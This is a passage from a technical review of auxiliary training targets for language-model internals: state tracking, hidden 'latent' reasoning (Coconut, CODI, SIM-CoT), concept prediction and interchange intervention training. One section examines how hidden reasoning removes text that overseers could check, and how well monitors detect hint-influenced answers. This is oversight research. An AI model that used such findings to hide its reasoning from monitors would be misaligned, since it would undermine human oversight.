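The best-known evidence that models can learn world states unaided comes from Othello, a board game in which each move flips some of the opponent's discs. Othello-GPT, a model with 25 million parameters, was trained only on lists of random legal moves and learned to predict which moves were legal. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports, in its summary of the research, that linear probes can read the board from the model's hidden states, and that the model first updates this board and then uses it to predict legal moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the experiments to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

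BART most likely failed to use the state in Alchemy because its training data differed from Othello's. In Othello, every move tests the model's knowledge of the board, because a small mistake about the discs can make an illegal move look legal. Alchemy has fewer than 15,000 training examples, and a model can predict much of an instruction's wording without knowing what the beakers contain. The chess results fit this explanation, since the model trained without state labels caught up with the one trained with them when it had enough games. In these experiments, state labels seem to serve mostly as a substitute for more training data.

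### Two ways to track the same state

A model that gives the right state can still compute it in different ways. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models on sequences of up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. After each rearrangement, the model had to give the current order:

loss = −Σ log p(sₜ | a₀, …, aₜ)

Here aₜ is a rearrangement and sₜ is the resulting order. The models learned one of two mechanisms, both of which combine rearrangements in groups, and did not seem to simulate them one by one.

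If three cups start in the order ABC and we swap the first two, then the last two, then repeat both swaps, the order becomes BAC, BCA, CBA and finally CAB. The first mechanism, which Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm, combines neighbouring moves. One layer merges the first two swaps into "move the first cup to the end" and does the same for the last two swaps. The next layer merges these into "move the first two cups to the end", which turns ABC into CAB. Each layer doubles the number of moves covered, so 4 moves take two layers and 128 take seven.

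In the second mechanism, the model first works out in its early layers whether the order is even or odd. Every swap changes one to the other, so after four swaps only the even orders ABC, BCA and CAB are possible. The model then merges moves as before to find which of the three is correct.

To tell the mechanisms apart, Li and colleagues replaced hidden states at each layer and measured how the answers changed. In models with the first mechanism, the number of positions at the start of the sequence whose hidden states no longer affected the answer grew exponentially with depth. Consistent with this, probes could decode parity from early layers only in models that used the shortcut. These patterns rule out some alternatives but don't prove that the models follow either algorithm exactly.

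Models with and without the shortcut were nearly perfect up to a certain sequence length and then failed abruptly, but those without it generally handled longer sequences. Training runs that differed only in the order of the data sometimes produced different mechanisms. Supervising the correct state at every step therefore doesn't determine how a model computes that state.

An earlier training task could determine which mechanism a model learned. When Li and colleagues first trained models to predict only the parity, the models later used the parity shortcut, including pretrained models that would otherwise have learned the first mechanism. When they first trained new models to predict the next token in artificial documents with a topic structure, the models always learned the first mechanism. Training on random documents had no such effect. This gives a developer some control over the mechanism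 without setting a target for any hidden state, though only in tasks simple enough that researchers know the candidate mechanisms.

### How well models track state in 2026

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, which tests how well models track four kinds of change to a set of variables, in sequences of 8 to 64,000 changes. The paper compares small transformers with small models that use Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that carries a fixed-size summary from token to token. The models were trained on sequences of up to 256 changes.

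| Kind of change | Example | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | x = 4, never changed | fails on much longer sequences | perfect on longer sequences |
| Overwritten | x = 4, later x = 2 | fails on much longer sequences | perfect on longer sequences |
| Updated from its own value | x = x + 5 | fails on much longer sequences | perfect on longer sequences |
| Swapped | x and y trade values | not fully learned even at training lengths | learned, but fails on much longer sequences |

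Models not trained on the benchmark did worse. Two versions of Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters, reached only about 90% accuracy on overwritten variables and did no better than guessing on swaps at any length. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6 did well on constant and overwritten variables. On the two harder kinds, their accuracy fell to chance when the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

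The key story needs only overwriting, which these frontier models handle well. A transformer can find the last sentence that describes the key moving, then the last one that describes the box moving. Swaps are harder because the latest mention of a variable doesn't give its value, which depends on a chain of earlier changes. Such chains matter in practice, since in many of the real code samples that the StateBench paper examined, the output also depends on most of the earlier steps.

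### Can an auxiliary loss make up for missing depth?

Mozer and colleagues trace the difficulty to the structure of transformers. If each state depends on the previous state and a new input,

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

then a model that follows the updates one by one must compute sₜ in a deeper layer than sₜ₋₁. Information never flows from a deep layer back to a shallow one while the model reads, so a model with 32 layers can make at most 32 such updates. Merging moves in groups avoids this limit when a single layer can perform each merger, because the number of layers then grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. Mozer and colleagues point out that the proofs show such solutions exist, not that training will find them.

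*ORION* (2026) proposes a direct form of state supervision for transformers, in which an auxiliary loss compares hidden states at chosen layers with the exact state at every step. If the target is at layer 10, that layer can use what layer 9 computed for earlier sentences when the model processes a new one, but not the previous state that layer 10 encoded. The model must therefore work out each new state afresh within ten layers. The loss can push the weights towards a way of doing this, such as merging moves, but it can't add layers or create a path from layer 10 back to layer 1.

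Experiments suggest that both the loss and the architecture matter. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) reports that transformers need frequent state labels to learn the task. A transformer trained from scratch on 15,000 program traces, some of which revealed a state only every eight commands, did not learn to track state, while a version of DeltaNet learned perfectly and continued to work on longer traces. Li, Guo and Andreas's transformers had succeeded with far more data and a label after every move. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) finds that transformers learn state tracking fairly efficiently for one fixed length, but need much more data to cover several lengths.

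Having the model write the state down is one way to provide the missing path, because the written words enter the first layer again. This may be why GPT-3 did better when it wrote states before its answers. Mozer and colleagues consider writing the state down wasteful for simple inferences, such as which kind of "bank" a story means, and recommend recurrent designs.

*PAR* (2026) combines recurrence with state supervision. Its model applies the same layers repeatedly, and the loss trains repetition k to give the state after k moves. After training on sequences of at most 16 moves, the model was nearly perfect on sequences of 256, where models trained with earlier kinds of supervision failed. Training every repetition to give the final answer works badly, according to the paper, because the early repetitions can't have computed it yet and the loss rewards shortcuts. An auxiliary loss can therefore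 help a lot when the architecture has enough steps to compute the target.

Repeating a transformer's layers doesn't by itself make its intermediate steps readable. In *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a model with repeated layers often gave the right final answer even though the correct intermediate states were hard to read from its earlier repetitions.

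## Intermediate steps and latent concepts as training targets

To avoid the work of labelling every state, some methods take their targets from the written steps of worked solutions, the internal features of another trained model, or the hidden states of the model being trained. The written steps have a meaning before training starts, but the features and hidden states are only numbers, so someone has to work out afterwards what they represent.

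### Reasoning without words

Language models often solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps before the answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. This is slow because every token takes another pass through the network. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method named Coconut, in which the model doesn't write out these steps. After the question, the model feeds its final-layer hidden state back in as the next input, in place of a word. It repeats this a fixed number of times and then writes the answer. Information still returns from the last layer to the first, but developers lose text they could have checked for signs of misbehaviour.

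Training begins with ordinary worked solutions. At stage k, Hao and colleagues replace the first k written steps with hidden steps z and compute the loss only on the text that is left:

loss = −Σ log p(remaining text | question, z₁, …, z_m)

This loss rewards hidden steps for helping to predict later text, whether or not they store the step they replaced. On ProsQA, a test in which the model must find a chain of "every X is a Y" statements, the small model GPT-2 scored 97.0% with Coconut and 77.5% with written reasoning. Hao and colleagues suggest that a hidden step can hold several possible next steps at once, letting the model search many paths in parallel. On school mathematics (GSM8K), Coconut scored lower than written reasoning, 34.1% to 42.9%.

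A later method, CODI, jointly trains one model to reason in written steps and in hidden states. When the model reasons in hidden states, training moves its hidden state just before the answer closer to the one it has there after writing out its steps. This supervises the end of the hidden reasoning, but not the individual steps.

### A written target for each hidden step

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, supply the missing targets. They add a second language model, the decoder, which receives a single hidden step z_k and has to write the k-th step of the worked solution, such as "0.3 × 120 = 36":

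total loss = −λ₁ Σ log p(answer | question, z₁, …, z_K) − λ₂ Σ log p_dec(step k | z_k)

The second term sends gradients through the decoder into z_k and the model that computed it. SituationSupervision trained a second decoder in much the same way, but to describe a story's state. SIM-CoT doesn't need its decoder after training, though a user can keep it to read the hidden steps.

The method was a response to unstable training. When Wei and colleagues gave Coconut five hidden steps, training sometimes collapsed and accuracy fell to 12.5%. In a failed run, the average distance between hidden steps was 4.2, compared with 28.3 in a normal one. The steps had become nearly identical, and although they still encoded numbers, they had lost almost all information about the operators. With the decoder, the distance was 32.8, and training stayed stable with up to eight hidden steps. Coconut doesn't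 always collapse, however. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports accuracies between 31.3% and 33.5% for Coconut with 6 to 21 hidden states, so the extra states neither hurt nor helped.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues ran the baselines themselves. The "published earlier" column gives results for the same baselines from previous papers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) list these results beside their own replications in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*

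| Method and model | Without decoder | Published earlier | With decoder | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 36.6% | 34.1% | 44.8% | 42.7% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 42.0% | 43.7% | 42.6% | 42.7% |
| Coconut, Llama 1B | 33.2% | 45.3% | 42.2% | 58.4% |
| CODI, Llama 1B | 52.7% | 55.6% | 56.1% | 58.4% |
| CODI, Llama 3B | 60.8% | not given | 62.3% | 71.5% |
| CODI, Llama 8B | 61.1% | not given | 64.1% | 71.7% |

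The gain is solid for Coconut on GPT-2, where SIM-CoT also beats written reasoning. Elsewhere, its size depends on the baseline. For CODI on the 1B model, the 3.4-point gain falls to half a point when measured against the earlier figure. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, 2026) tested the released versions of both models and found a similar difference, 56.1% against 55.5%. The earlier figure for Coconut on Llama 1B may be too high, since Dilgren and Wiegreffe reached only 35.7%.

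At 8B, SIM-CoT is still 7.6 points behind written reasoning, although Wei and colleagues describe it as closing the gap on larger models. It uses about a quarter as many tokens, and on three other arithmetic tests it averages 65.2%, against 62.6% for written reasoning. A larger decoder didn't help. The 1B model scored 50.4% with a 3B decoder, which is worse than with no decoder.

### Whether the answer depends on the hidden steps

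In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, about a harvest of 120 watermelons, the decoder turns the hidden steps into 0.3 × 120 = 36, then 120 − 36 = 84, and so on to the correct answer of 21. However, the model might not use these steps, because it could compute the answer directly from the question.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested whether Coconut and CODI depend on their hidden reasoning by cutting it short. On ProsQA and a similar logic test, the models almost always gave the same answer even with no hidden steps. They also trained models that could each answer immediately, after hidden steps, or after written steps. On the logic tests, immediate answers scored within 0.4 points of answers given after hidden steps. Coconut's advantage on ProsQA therefore seems to come from training on worked solutions, which improved the shared weights, rather than from a search in the hidden steps.

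On GSM8K, cutting the reasoning short did change answers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for the worked solution in the ten tokens that the output layer would rank highest for each hidden step. They found a complete solution in 65 to 93% of correctly answered problems and 24 to 36% of wrongly answered ones. When they searched for solutions to other problems, they found one at most 8% of the time. These rates count numbers that appear in the question as found. Without that allowance, the rate for correctly answered problems fell to between 8 and 17% in three of the four models, which mostly encoded the result of each step but not the numbers that went into it.

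Dilgren and Wiegreffe then changed one number in the question and checked whether the decoded result changed as it should. For Coconut on GPT-2, every step passed all three such checks in 67% of correct answers. This is good evidence that the hidden steps compute something like the written ones, but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't establish that the answer depends on the hidden steps.

Swapping hidden states between problems tests whether a model uses an intermediate value. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) uses pairs of three-step problems that share their last input but differ in an intermediate value. Copying the hidden state from one problem into the other at the start of the hidden reasoning switched the answer to the one implied by the new value in 90% of cases. The rate was 80% at the first hidden step, 72% at the second, and 0.5% by the fifth. The model therefore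 used the intermediate value only early on, and if a probe or decoder can still read that value from the fifth step, it is reading information the model doesn't use there.

Results from other settings are less encouraging. In models that reason about images, *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) found that replacing the hidden steps with random noise barely changed the answers. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) proposes a control for such studies, a model trained in the same stages as Coconut but with a fixed learned vector in place of each hidden step. A pattern that also appears in this model can't be evidence of reasoning passed from one hidden step to the next.

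Most of these tests used models trained without a target for each step, so they don't show whether SIM-CoT's targets make a model rely more on its hidden steps. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) includes SIM-CoT and reports that models take shortcuts around the hidden steps to varying degrees, depending on the method. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) offers some support for step targets. Coconut's reasoning became less responsive, by the paper's measure of faithfulness, around the stage that removes the last written step. Adding the first token of each replaced step's conclusion as a target gave better results than standard training, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

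### Using the decoder as a monitor

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether SIM-CoT's decoder helps people oversee a model. They added hints such as "I think the answer is 1020" to questions and checked whether a monitor could detect when the hint had changed the answer. They first fine-tuned the models to follow hints so that there would be enough such cases.

Giving the monitor the decoder's text did not improve detection over giving it the answer alone. On commonsense questions, the decoder produced the same pattern beginning with "People" for every hidden step. On mathematics problems, its output was noisy and repetitive but often contained numbers from the real calculation. Reading the hidden steps through the model's own output layer worked better on these problems and raised detection to the level achieved with written reasoning. This worked for both CODI and SIM-CoT, so the decoder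 was not needed.

The most reliable monitor overall was a probe on the hidden states at the answer. When Ferreira and colleagues applied it to a different set of commonsense questions, its AUC was 0.74 for CODI and 0.53 for SIM-CoT, where 0.5 is chance. The experiments cover one 1B model and behaviour the researchers had trained into it, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Still, they are the most direct test of SIM-CoT's claim to interpretability, and the extra supervision did not make the model easier to monitor.

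### Concepts extracted from another model

Worked solutions exist for only some kinds of text. Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, get targets for any text from a model that someone has already trained. Their method, CoCoMix, starts from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a short list of active features:

c = TopK(E h), ĥ = D c

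E and D are matrices, and TopK keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible. Many of the resulting features respond to something recognisable, such as website addresses, although nobody specified them in advance. Tack and colleagues use an existing autoencoder for the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and call its features concepts.

At each token, they select the concepts that matter most for predicting the token that actually comes next. A concept's score is its value times the gradient of GPT-2's prediction loss with respect to that value. A concept with value 3 and gradient 0.1 scores 0.3, so it loses to one with value 1 and gradient 0.8. The new model must predict the selected set I from its own hidden state:

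total loss = −log p(next token) − (λ/|I|) Σ log p(concept i), summed over i in I

The selected concepts depend on the next token, which the model hasn't seen yet, so predicting them is partly a second way of predicting what comes next. CoCoMix then compresses the predicted concepts into one vector and inserts it after the current token's hidden state, where later layers can use it. Those layers also receive the ordinary hidden states, so information can reach them without passing through the concepts.

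Tack and colleagues trained models with up to 1.38 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. The largest matched ordinary training with 21.5% fewer tokens, but each token took more computation because the later layers process two vectors per token. In a shorter comparison using 20 billion tokens, the 1.38B model averaged 49.7% on five benchmarks, compared with 48.7% for ordinary training and 49.1% for a model trained to imitate GPT-2's output probabilities. The gains are small but appear at all three model sizes, even though GPT-2 was much smaller than two of the models that learned from it.

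In experiments on a 69-million-parameter model, predicting concepts without inserting them gave a modest improvement, and inserting a vector without the prediction loss had little effect. Adding learned tokens that gave the model similar extra computation also did worse than CoCoMix. Choosing concepts by their score worked better than choosing the most active ones, and saved 17.5% of the training tokens. Performance dropped when the target was GPT-2's whole hidden state instead of selected concepts, perhaps because much of a hidden state is irrelevant to the next token.

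The evidence on interpretability is more limited. Tack and colleagues show that a user can steer their model by raising the value of a concept it predicts. After "The best platform for buying tickets is the", raising a concept related to site addresses made the model continue with "website, Ticketmaster.com". They report only selected examples, with no success rate and no test of removing a concept. About 6% of the concepts had almost no weight in the inserted vector, so the model can predict those concepts correctly and still make almost no use of them.

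Later work does not use a teacher. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) groups the model's own hidden states over several tokens, matches each group to entries in a learned codebook, and trains the model to predict the next group's entries before it predicts the words. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a version that predicts a weighted mix of codebook entries and compares it with the next group's actual vector. A "concept" here is any summary of several tokens that turns out to be predictable, and it needn't correspond to anything a person would name.

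### Predicting the next hidden state

Teoh and colleagues go further and use the model's next hidden state as the target. Their helper network f receives the current hidden state and the next token:

total loss = next-token loss + λ₁ · distance(h_{t+1}, f(h_t, x_{t+1})) + λ₂ · KL

The KL term compares the next-token probabilities computed from the real and the predicted hidden state. It trains only the helper.

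In the story about the key, suppose the model has read "Mia carries the box to the" and the next word is "attic". An ordinary transformer can then retrieve what was in the box from the earlier text. The helper has no access to that text, so it can predict a hidden state that places the key in the attic only if h_t already records that the key is in the box. Training therefore pushes the model to carry a summary of the text forward in its hidden states. The idea behind Teoh and colleagues' proof is to repeat this step to the end of the text, using each hidden state to predict a token and the helper to get the next hidden state.

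The proof shows that the summary is complete, but not that it is compact. A hidden state that stored every past token would also meet the proof's conditions, since the helper could add the new token to the list. Any compactness has to come from the hidden state's limited size and the helper's simplicity.

The loss also has a trivial solution in which all hidden states are identical and therefore easy to predict. Next-token training works against this, since identical states would give the same prediction at every position. Teoh and colleagues also block gradients through the target, so training can't move h_{t+1} towards the helper's guess. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) analyses this kind of collapse and a second problem, drift in directions of the hidden state that the output layer ignores. A low loss on hidden states therefore doesn't guarantee good predictions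 of tokens.

### Taxi routes and other tests

Teoh and colleagues trained models on random taxi routes through Manhattan, written as lists of turns. They compared next-latent prediction with ordinary training and with multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several future tokens. Models trained with each of the three methods always chose a legal next turn on familiar kinds of route, so the other measures are more informative.

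| Measure | Next token | Multi-token | Next latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes between new pairs of places | 97.0% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| Valid routes despite random detours | 85.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Same continuation after two routes to one place | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Effective number of dimensions used | 160.1 | 57.7 | 52.7 |

Next-latent prediction gives the most coherent map, but multi-token prediction accounts for most of the improvement on detours and dimensions. The third row shows the clearest difference. It measures whether the model treats two routes as equivalent once they reach the same intersection, and a perfect map would score 1.

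Results on other small tasks were stronger. In Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 33.1% to 54.8% with a training target one step ahead, while multi-token prediction reached 39.2%. With a training target eight steps ahead, the two methods were almost equal, at 58.7% and 57.3%. On sequences of moves that rearrange five objects, a two-layer transformer trained on 12 moves failed at 36, but the helper, run by itself as a recurrent network, stayed above 95% accuracy. This fits the earlier evidence that a network tracks state more easily when it can pass its last state forward.

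The gains are very small in ordinary language modelling. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens with targets two steps ahead averaged 59.2% on benchmarks, compared with 58.8% for ordinary training. It was slightly worse at predicting the next token (perplexity 10.88 against 10.52). The practical benefit was generation up to 3.3 times as fast, because the helper can draft several tokens for the main model to check.

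Other researchers have already used the loss. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) adds it to improve generalisation from limited data, and *Multimodal Latent Reasoning via Predictive Embeddings* (2026) uses it to regularise a model that handles images and text. *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* (2026) adds a second predictor that works over longer stretches of text. It is better than Teoh and colleagues' method at predicting tokens further ahead, and about as good at predicting the nearest ones.

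### What a target without a name leaves unread

Teoh and colleagues fit linear probes to models trained on children's stories. The probes predicted words up to 20 tokens ahead better from next-latent models than from ordinary ones. This suggests that the hidden states of next-latent models contain more information about where a story is going, but it doesn't identify which facts they contain, and Teoh and colleagues did not otherwise study what the states represent. A hidden state with fewer dimensions may be easier to study, but its dimensions are still unlabeled. According to *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, the individual numbers in the state also remain as arbitrary as they are after training on outputs alone.

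When targets have human meanings, people can catch their failures. Anyone can see that "People" is not a step in an argument, or that 0.3 × 120 is not 40. Worked solutions also add information that the model may not have, which is probably why training on them helped with logic problems even when the model didn't use the hidden steps. A target taken from the model's own states can't add such information, but it is available at every token of any text and needs no annotator. CoCoMix falls between these two kinds of target. Its concepts can have names, but the names come from interpreting GPT-2 and may not describe how the new model uses those concepts.

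## Training a hidden variable to play a specified causal role

SIM-CoT trains hidden steps so that a decoder can turn them into text, but the decoder's loss is the same whether or not the answer depends on those steps. Interchange intervention training (IIT) directly trains the network to have that dependence. It copies part of the hidden state from a run on one input into a run on another, and trains the network to give the answer that should result. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*.

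### A sum in two steps

Suppose a network has to add three numbers, a, b and c. The designer first writes a small program for the task, called a causal model:

s = a + b
y = s + c

The designer then assigns s to a part of the network, such as a block of neurons in one layer. Call this part h₁. Each training step uses two inputs, a base (1, 2, 3) and a source (4, 5, 6):

1. In the causal model, s is 9 for the source. Setting s to 9 while the model processes the base gives 9 + 3 = 12.
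2. The network processes the source, and the trainer saves h₁.
3. The network processes the base, but the trainer replaces h₁ with the saved value before the later layers run.
4. Training pushes the resulting output towards 12.

The correct answers to the two inputs are 6 and 15, so the network can't output 12 by solving just one of them. An output of 6 would mean that h₁ has no effect, and an output of 15 would mean that h₁ carries the whole sum, including c. If h₁ carried only a or only b, the output would be 9.

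With N for the network and C for the causal model, the loss is

IIT loss = Σ loss(N(base, with h₁ from source), C(base, with s from source))

where the sum runs over pairs of inputs. Geiger and colleagues add this to the ordinary task loss. The gradient flows back through both runs, so the early layers learn to compute a + b while the later layers learn to use it. Nobody specifies a value for h₁ itself. The network could store 9 as 9, as 18 or in some other code, provided that the later layers can read it.

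### How this differs from asking for a readable variable

With the kind of auxiliary loss described earlier, a + b only has to be decodable:

decodability loss = Σ loss(probe(h₁), a + b)

If the two-number model has h₁ = a + b, h₂ = a + b + c, and an output that copies h₂, the task loss and the decodability loss are both zero. But after the swap the output is still 6, so with squared error the IIT loss for this pair is (6 − 12)² = 36. If instead h₂ holds only c and the output is h₁ + h₂, all three losses are zero.

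Geiger and colleagues give an example in which the variable does affect the output, but not quite as it should. Their network has to answer "true" only if both its inputs are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it computes

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂
h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1. It gets all four possible inputs right. Now copy h₁ from (true, false), where it is 0.45, into (false, true), where h₂ is 0.5. Both variables stand for a true input, so the answer should be "true", but the sum is only 0.95. Of the 32 possible swaps, 6 fail, which gives an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25%. After one IIT update, all 32 succeed. h₁ still depends slightly on x₂, much like a concept value with leakage, but no longer enough to change an answer.

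### Digits, commands and sentences

Geiger and colleagues tested IIT on three tasks. In the digit task, an image shows four handwritten digits, and the top-left one determines which of the other three is the answer. The test images placed digits in positions where they had not appeared during training. In the navigation task, a network reads a command and a map and writes a sequence of moves. The tests for this task used new combinations of colour and shape or of size and shape, a new direction of travel, or longer routes.

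The table shows the percentage of correct answers on these tests, along with the percentage of correct swaps for digits.

| Training | Digits | Digits, swaps | New colour | New size | New direction | Longer routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 20.6 | 56.0 | 41.7 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| With decodability loss | 0.0 | 20.5 | 76.9 | 39.5 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| With IIT | 93.9 | 94.9 | 74.1 | 65.7 | 0.3 | 10.2 |
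| With both | 96.0 | 96.6 | 80.4 | 74.8 | 14.7 | 25.8 |

The digit result is less impressive than it looks. Geiger and colleagues also swapped hidden states between positions, for example from top right to bottom left, which teaches the network that a 3 means the same thing in every position. Without these swaps, test accuracy was 0.09%. Cutting up and recombining the images, with no intervention on hidden states, reached 90.9%. The decodability loss was tested without such help, so the comparison is unfair to it.

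The navigation results are a better comparison. IIT helped much more than the decodability loss on new sizes and slightly less on new colours, and using both did best on every test. Even the model trained with both didn't reliably follow the causal model on longer routes, where only 8.5% of swaps gave the predicted moves.

For the third task, BERT had to judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. The causal model had a single intermediate variable, the relation between the two verb phrases ("happily eats some stale bread" entails "eats some bread"). When Geiger and colleagues assigned this variable to the hidden state above the verb at layer 6 or later, IIT brought both task accuracy and swap accuracy close to 100%. Training on recombined sentences also gave near-perfect task accuracy, but very low swap accuracy. This is the clearest evidence that IIT changes how a model reaches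 its answers, since both models did equally well on the task but only the one trained with IIT followed the causal model.

### Replacing the hand-written causal model

The designer needs a causal model that gives the right answer to every input. If the causal model is wrong, the IIT loss trains the network to make the same mistakes. More than one causal model may be right. For example, a + (b + c) gives the same totals as (a + b) + c, and IIT trains the network to follow whichever the designer chose. Designers can write a correct causal model for sums and grid worlds, but not for most of what a language model does.

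The target outputs can come from edited texts. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) uses restaurant reviews that people rewrote to change one concept, such as the quality of the food. The method trains a copy of an existing rating model. The copy reads the original review, but the part of its hidden state assigned to food is taken from another review with the desired opinion of the food. The copy is trained to output the rating that the original model gives the rewritten review.

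The finished copy predicts how a change of opinion about the food would alter the original model's rating. For BERT, the prediction error was 0.45, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier methods. The copies also rated reviews about as well as the originals, with F1 scores within 0.03 for all four models tested.

A second version, which received the change as a special token in its input, also had an error of 0.45, so swapping hidden states wasn't necessary for this result. The hidden-state version was better at predicting changes in its own ratings. For GPT-2, its error was 0.41, compared with 0.55 for the token version, when training used existing reviews matched by their labels. With human rewrites, the difference was smaller (0.36 compared with 0.38). In a sample review, "loud" was among the words that most affected the rating through the "noise" part, but not in a model trained only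 to make the concepts decodable. The "service" part also responded to "delicious".

A larger neural network can also take the place of the causal model. In *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021) train a small BERT to imitate the standard 12-layer one. In both models, they replace some of the hidden states for one input with those from another, and they train the small model to match the large one's output. In their example, some hidden states for "I ate some ___" are replaced with those from "The water ___ solid". The large model then predicts "pizza" and the small one "salad", so training moves the small one towards "pizza".

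For a six-layer small model trained on the same text, adding swaps to ordinary distillation reduced perplexity from 15.69 to 13.45 and raised the average score on GLUE, a set of language tests, from 75.8 to 77.1. Swaps need extra passes through both models, so the runs with swaps used more computation. Matching the large model's swapped states doesn't make the small model easier to interpret, because nobody knows what those states mean in the large model.

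### Parts that should have no effect

IIT tests only the parts of the network that the designer assigned to a variable. Suppose the adding network has h₁ = a + b, h₃ = a + b + c and h₄ = a + b, and its output is h₃ + h₁ − h₄. On any ordinary input, h₁ and h₄ cancel, so the output equals h₃. The swap still gives 6 + 9 − 3 = 12, as the causal model requires. The IIT loss is zero for every pair of inputs, even though the network computes the full sum in h₃ without using h₁.

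Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *InterpBench* with a stricter version of the method. They add a loss for every part u that has no assigned variable:

strictness loss = Σ loss(N(base, with u from source), correct answer for base)

Copying h₃ from the source changes the output from 6 to 15, so this loss penalises the network above. The designer must now also assign a part to c, because c has to be able to affect the answer.

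Gupta and colleagues used the strict version to build 86 small transformers that each carry out a known algorithm. Researchers can use these models to test tools meant to find the algorithm inside a network. Models trained with plain IIT passed all the swap tests on held-out data, but parts outside the intended algorithm often had a large effect on their output. In the strict models, swapping these parts or setting them to their average value had little or no effect.

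Training had made swaps of the unassigned parts harmless, but setting those parts to zero still changed the output. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithms may therefore be "not entirely true", though they note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the IIT loss is zero for all pairs of inputs, the causal model is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning that swapping a variable in the causal model and swapping its assigned part in the network always give the same answer. The proof is short because the loss directly measures disagreement between the two answers.

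Trying every pair is impractical. If a, b and c each range from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. For the sentence task, Geiger and colleagues had 500,000 training examples, which make 250 billion pairs. They drew 20 sources for each of 50,000 base examples, or one in every 250,000 pairs. High accuracy on held-out swaps is good evidence about similar swaps, but the proof doesn't cover them.

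The results of IIT also depend on which part of the network is assigned to each variable. In the digit task, IIT worked only when each variable's part lay directly above its own quarter of the image, and assigning variables to layers near the output was ineffective. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) warns that different assignments can give different results. A failed run therefore doesn't show that the network can't implement the causal model.

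### When the mapping does the work

Researchers also use swaps to test whether a network trained without IIT follows some causal model. Since they don't know where such a network stores a + b, they train a mapping that rewrites the hidden state as a list of numbers, one or more of which should represent a + b. They swap those numbers, convert the list back into a hidden state, and run the rest of the network.

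Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is uninformative if the mapping can be any reversible function. Suppose the network actually adds b and c first. As long as its hidden state distinguishes every input, the mapping can recover a and b from that state and compute their sum. After the swap, the reverse mapping can return any hidden state that makes the network output 12, such as the one for (4, 5, 3). The proof assumes that the network solves the task and that some hidden state produces each possible output. Under these and some milder conditions, any network fits any causal model.

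Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings on Pythia, a family of small language models, using the task of saying who receives an object in a short story about two people. A flexible mapping reached 100% swap accuracy even on models with random weights, which have learned nothing. The mapping failed on names absent from its training data, so testing on new material catches at least some of these false matches. The accuracy of linear mappings followed the models' real ability more closely. Hewitt and Liang found the same weakness in larger probes.

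The proof applies to anyone who checks the result of IIT with a flexible mapping learned afterwards. It is not a direct objection to IIT itself, where the designer chooses the part in advance and training changes the network. Restricting the mapping to linear functions is a reasonable response, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly.

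*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear mappings can also make an unused variable appear to control a model's output. For example, a model could store the subject's gender as −1 for men and 1 for women, in a number that nothing else in the model uses. A second number is −0.5 for singular subjects, and the model writes "are" instead of "is" when this number is positive. A linear mapping can pick out the diagonal direction, along which both numbers increase equally. Swapping the value along this direction from "the woman" into "the man" raises both numbers by 1. The second number becomes 0.5, so the model writes "are" and gender appears to control the verb.

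They found such false variables in trained language models, in grammatical agreement and in the addition of two-digit numbers. They conclude that passing swap tests is necessary but not sufficient for a variable to be real. The example h₃ + h₁ − h₄ suggests that the same caution applies to networks trained with plain IIT.

### Large language models

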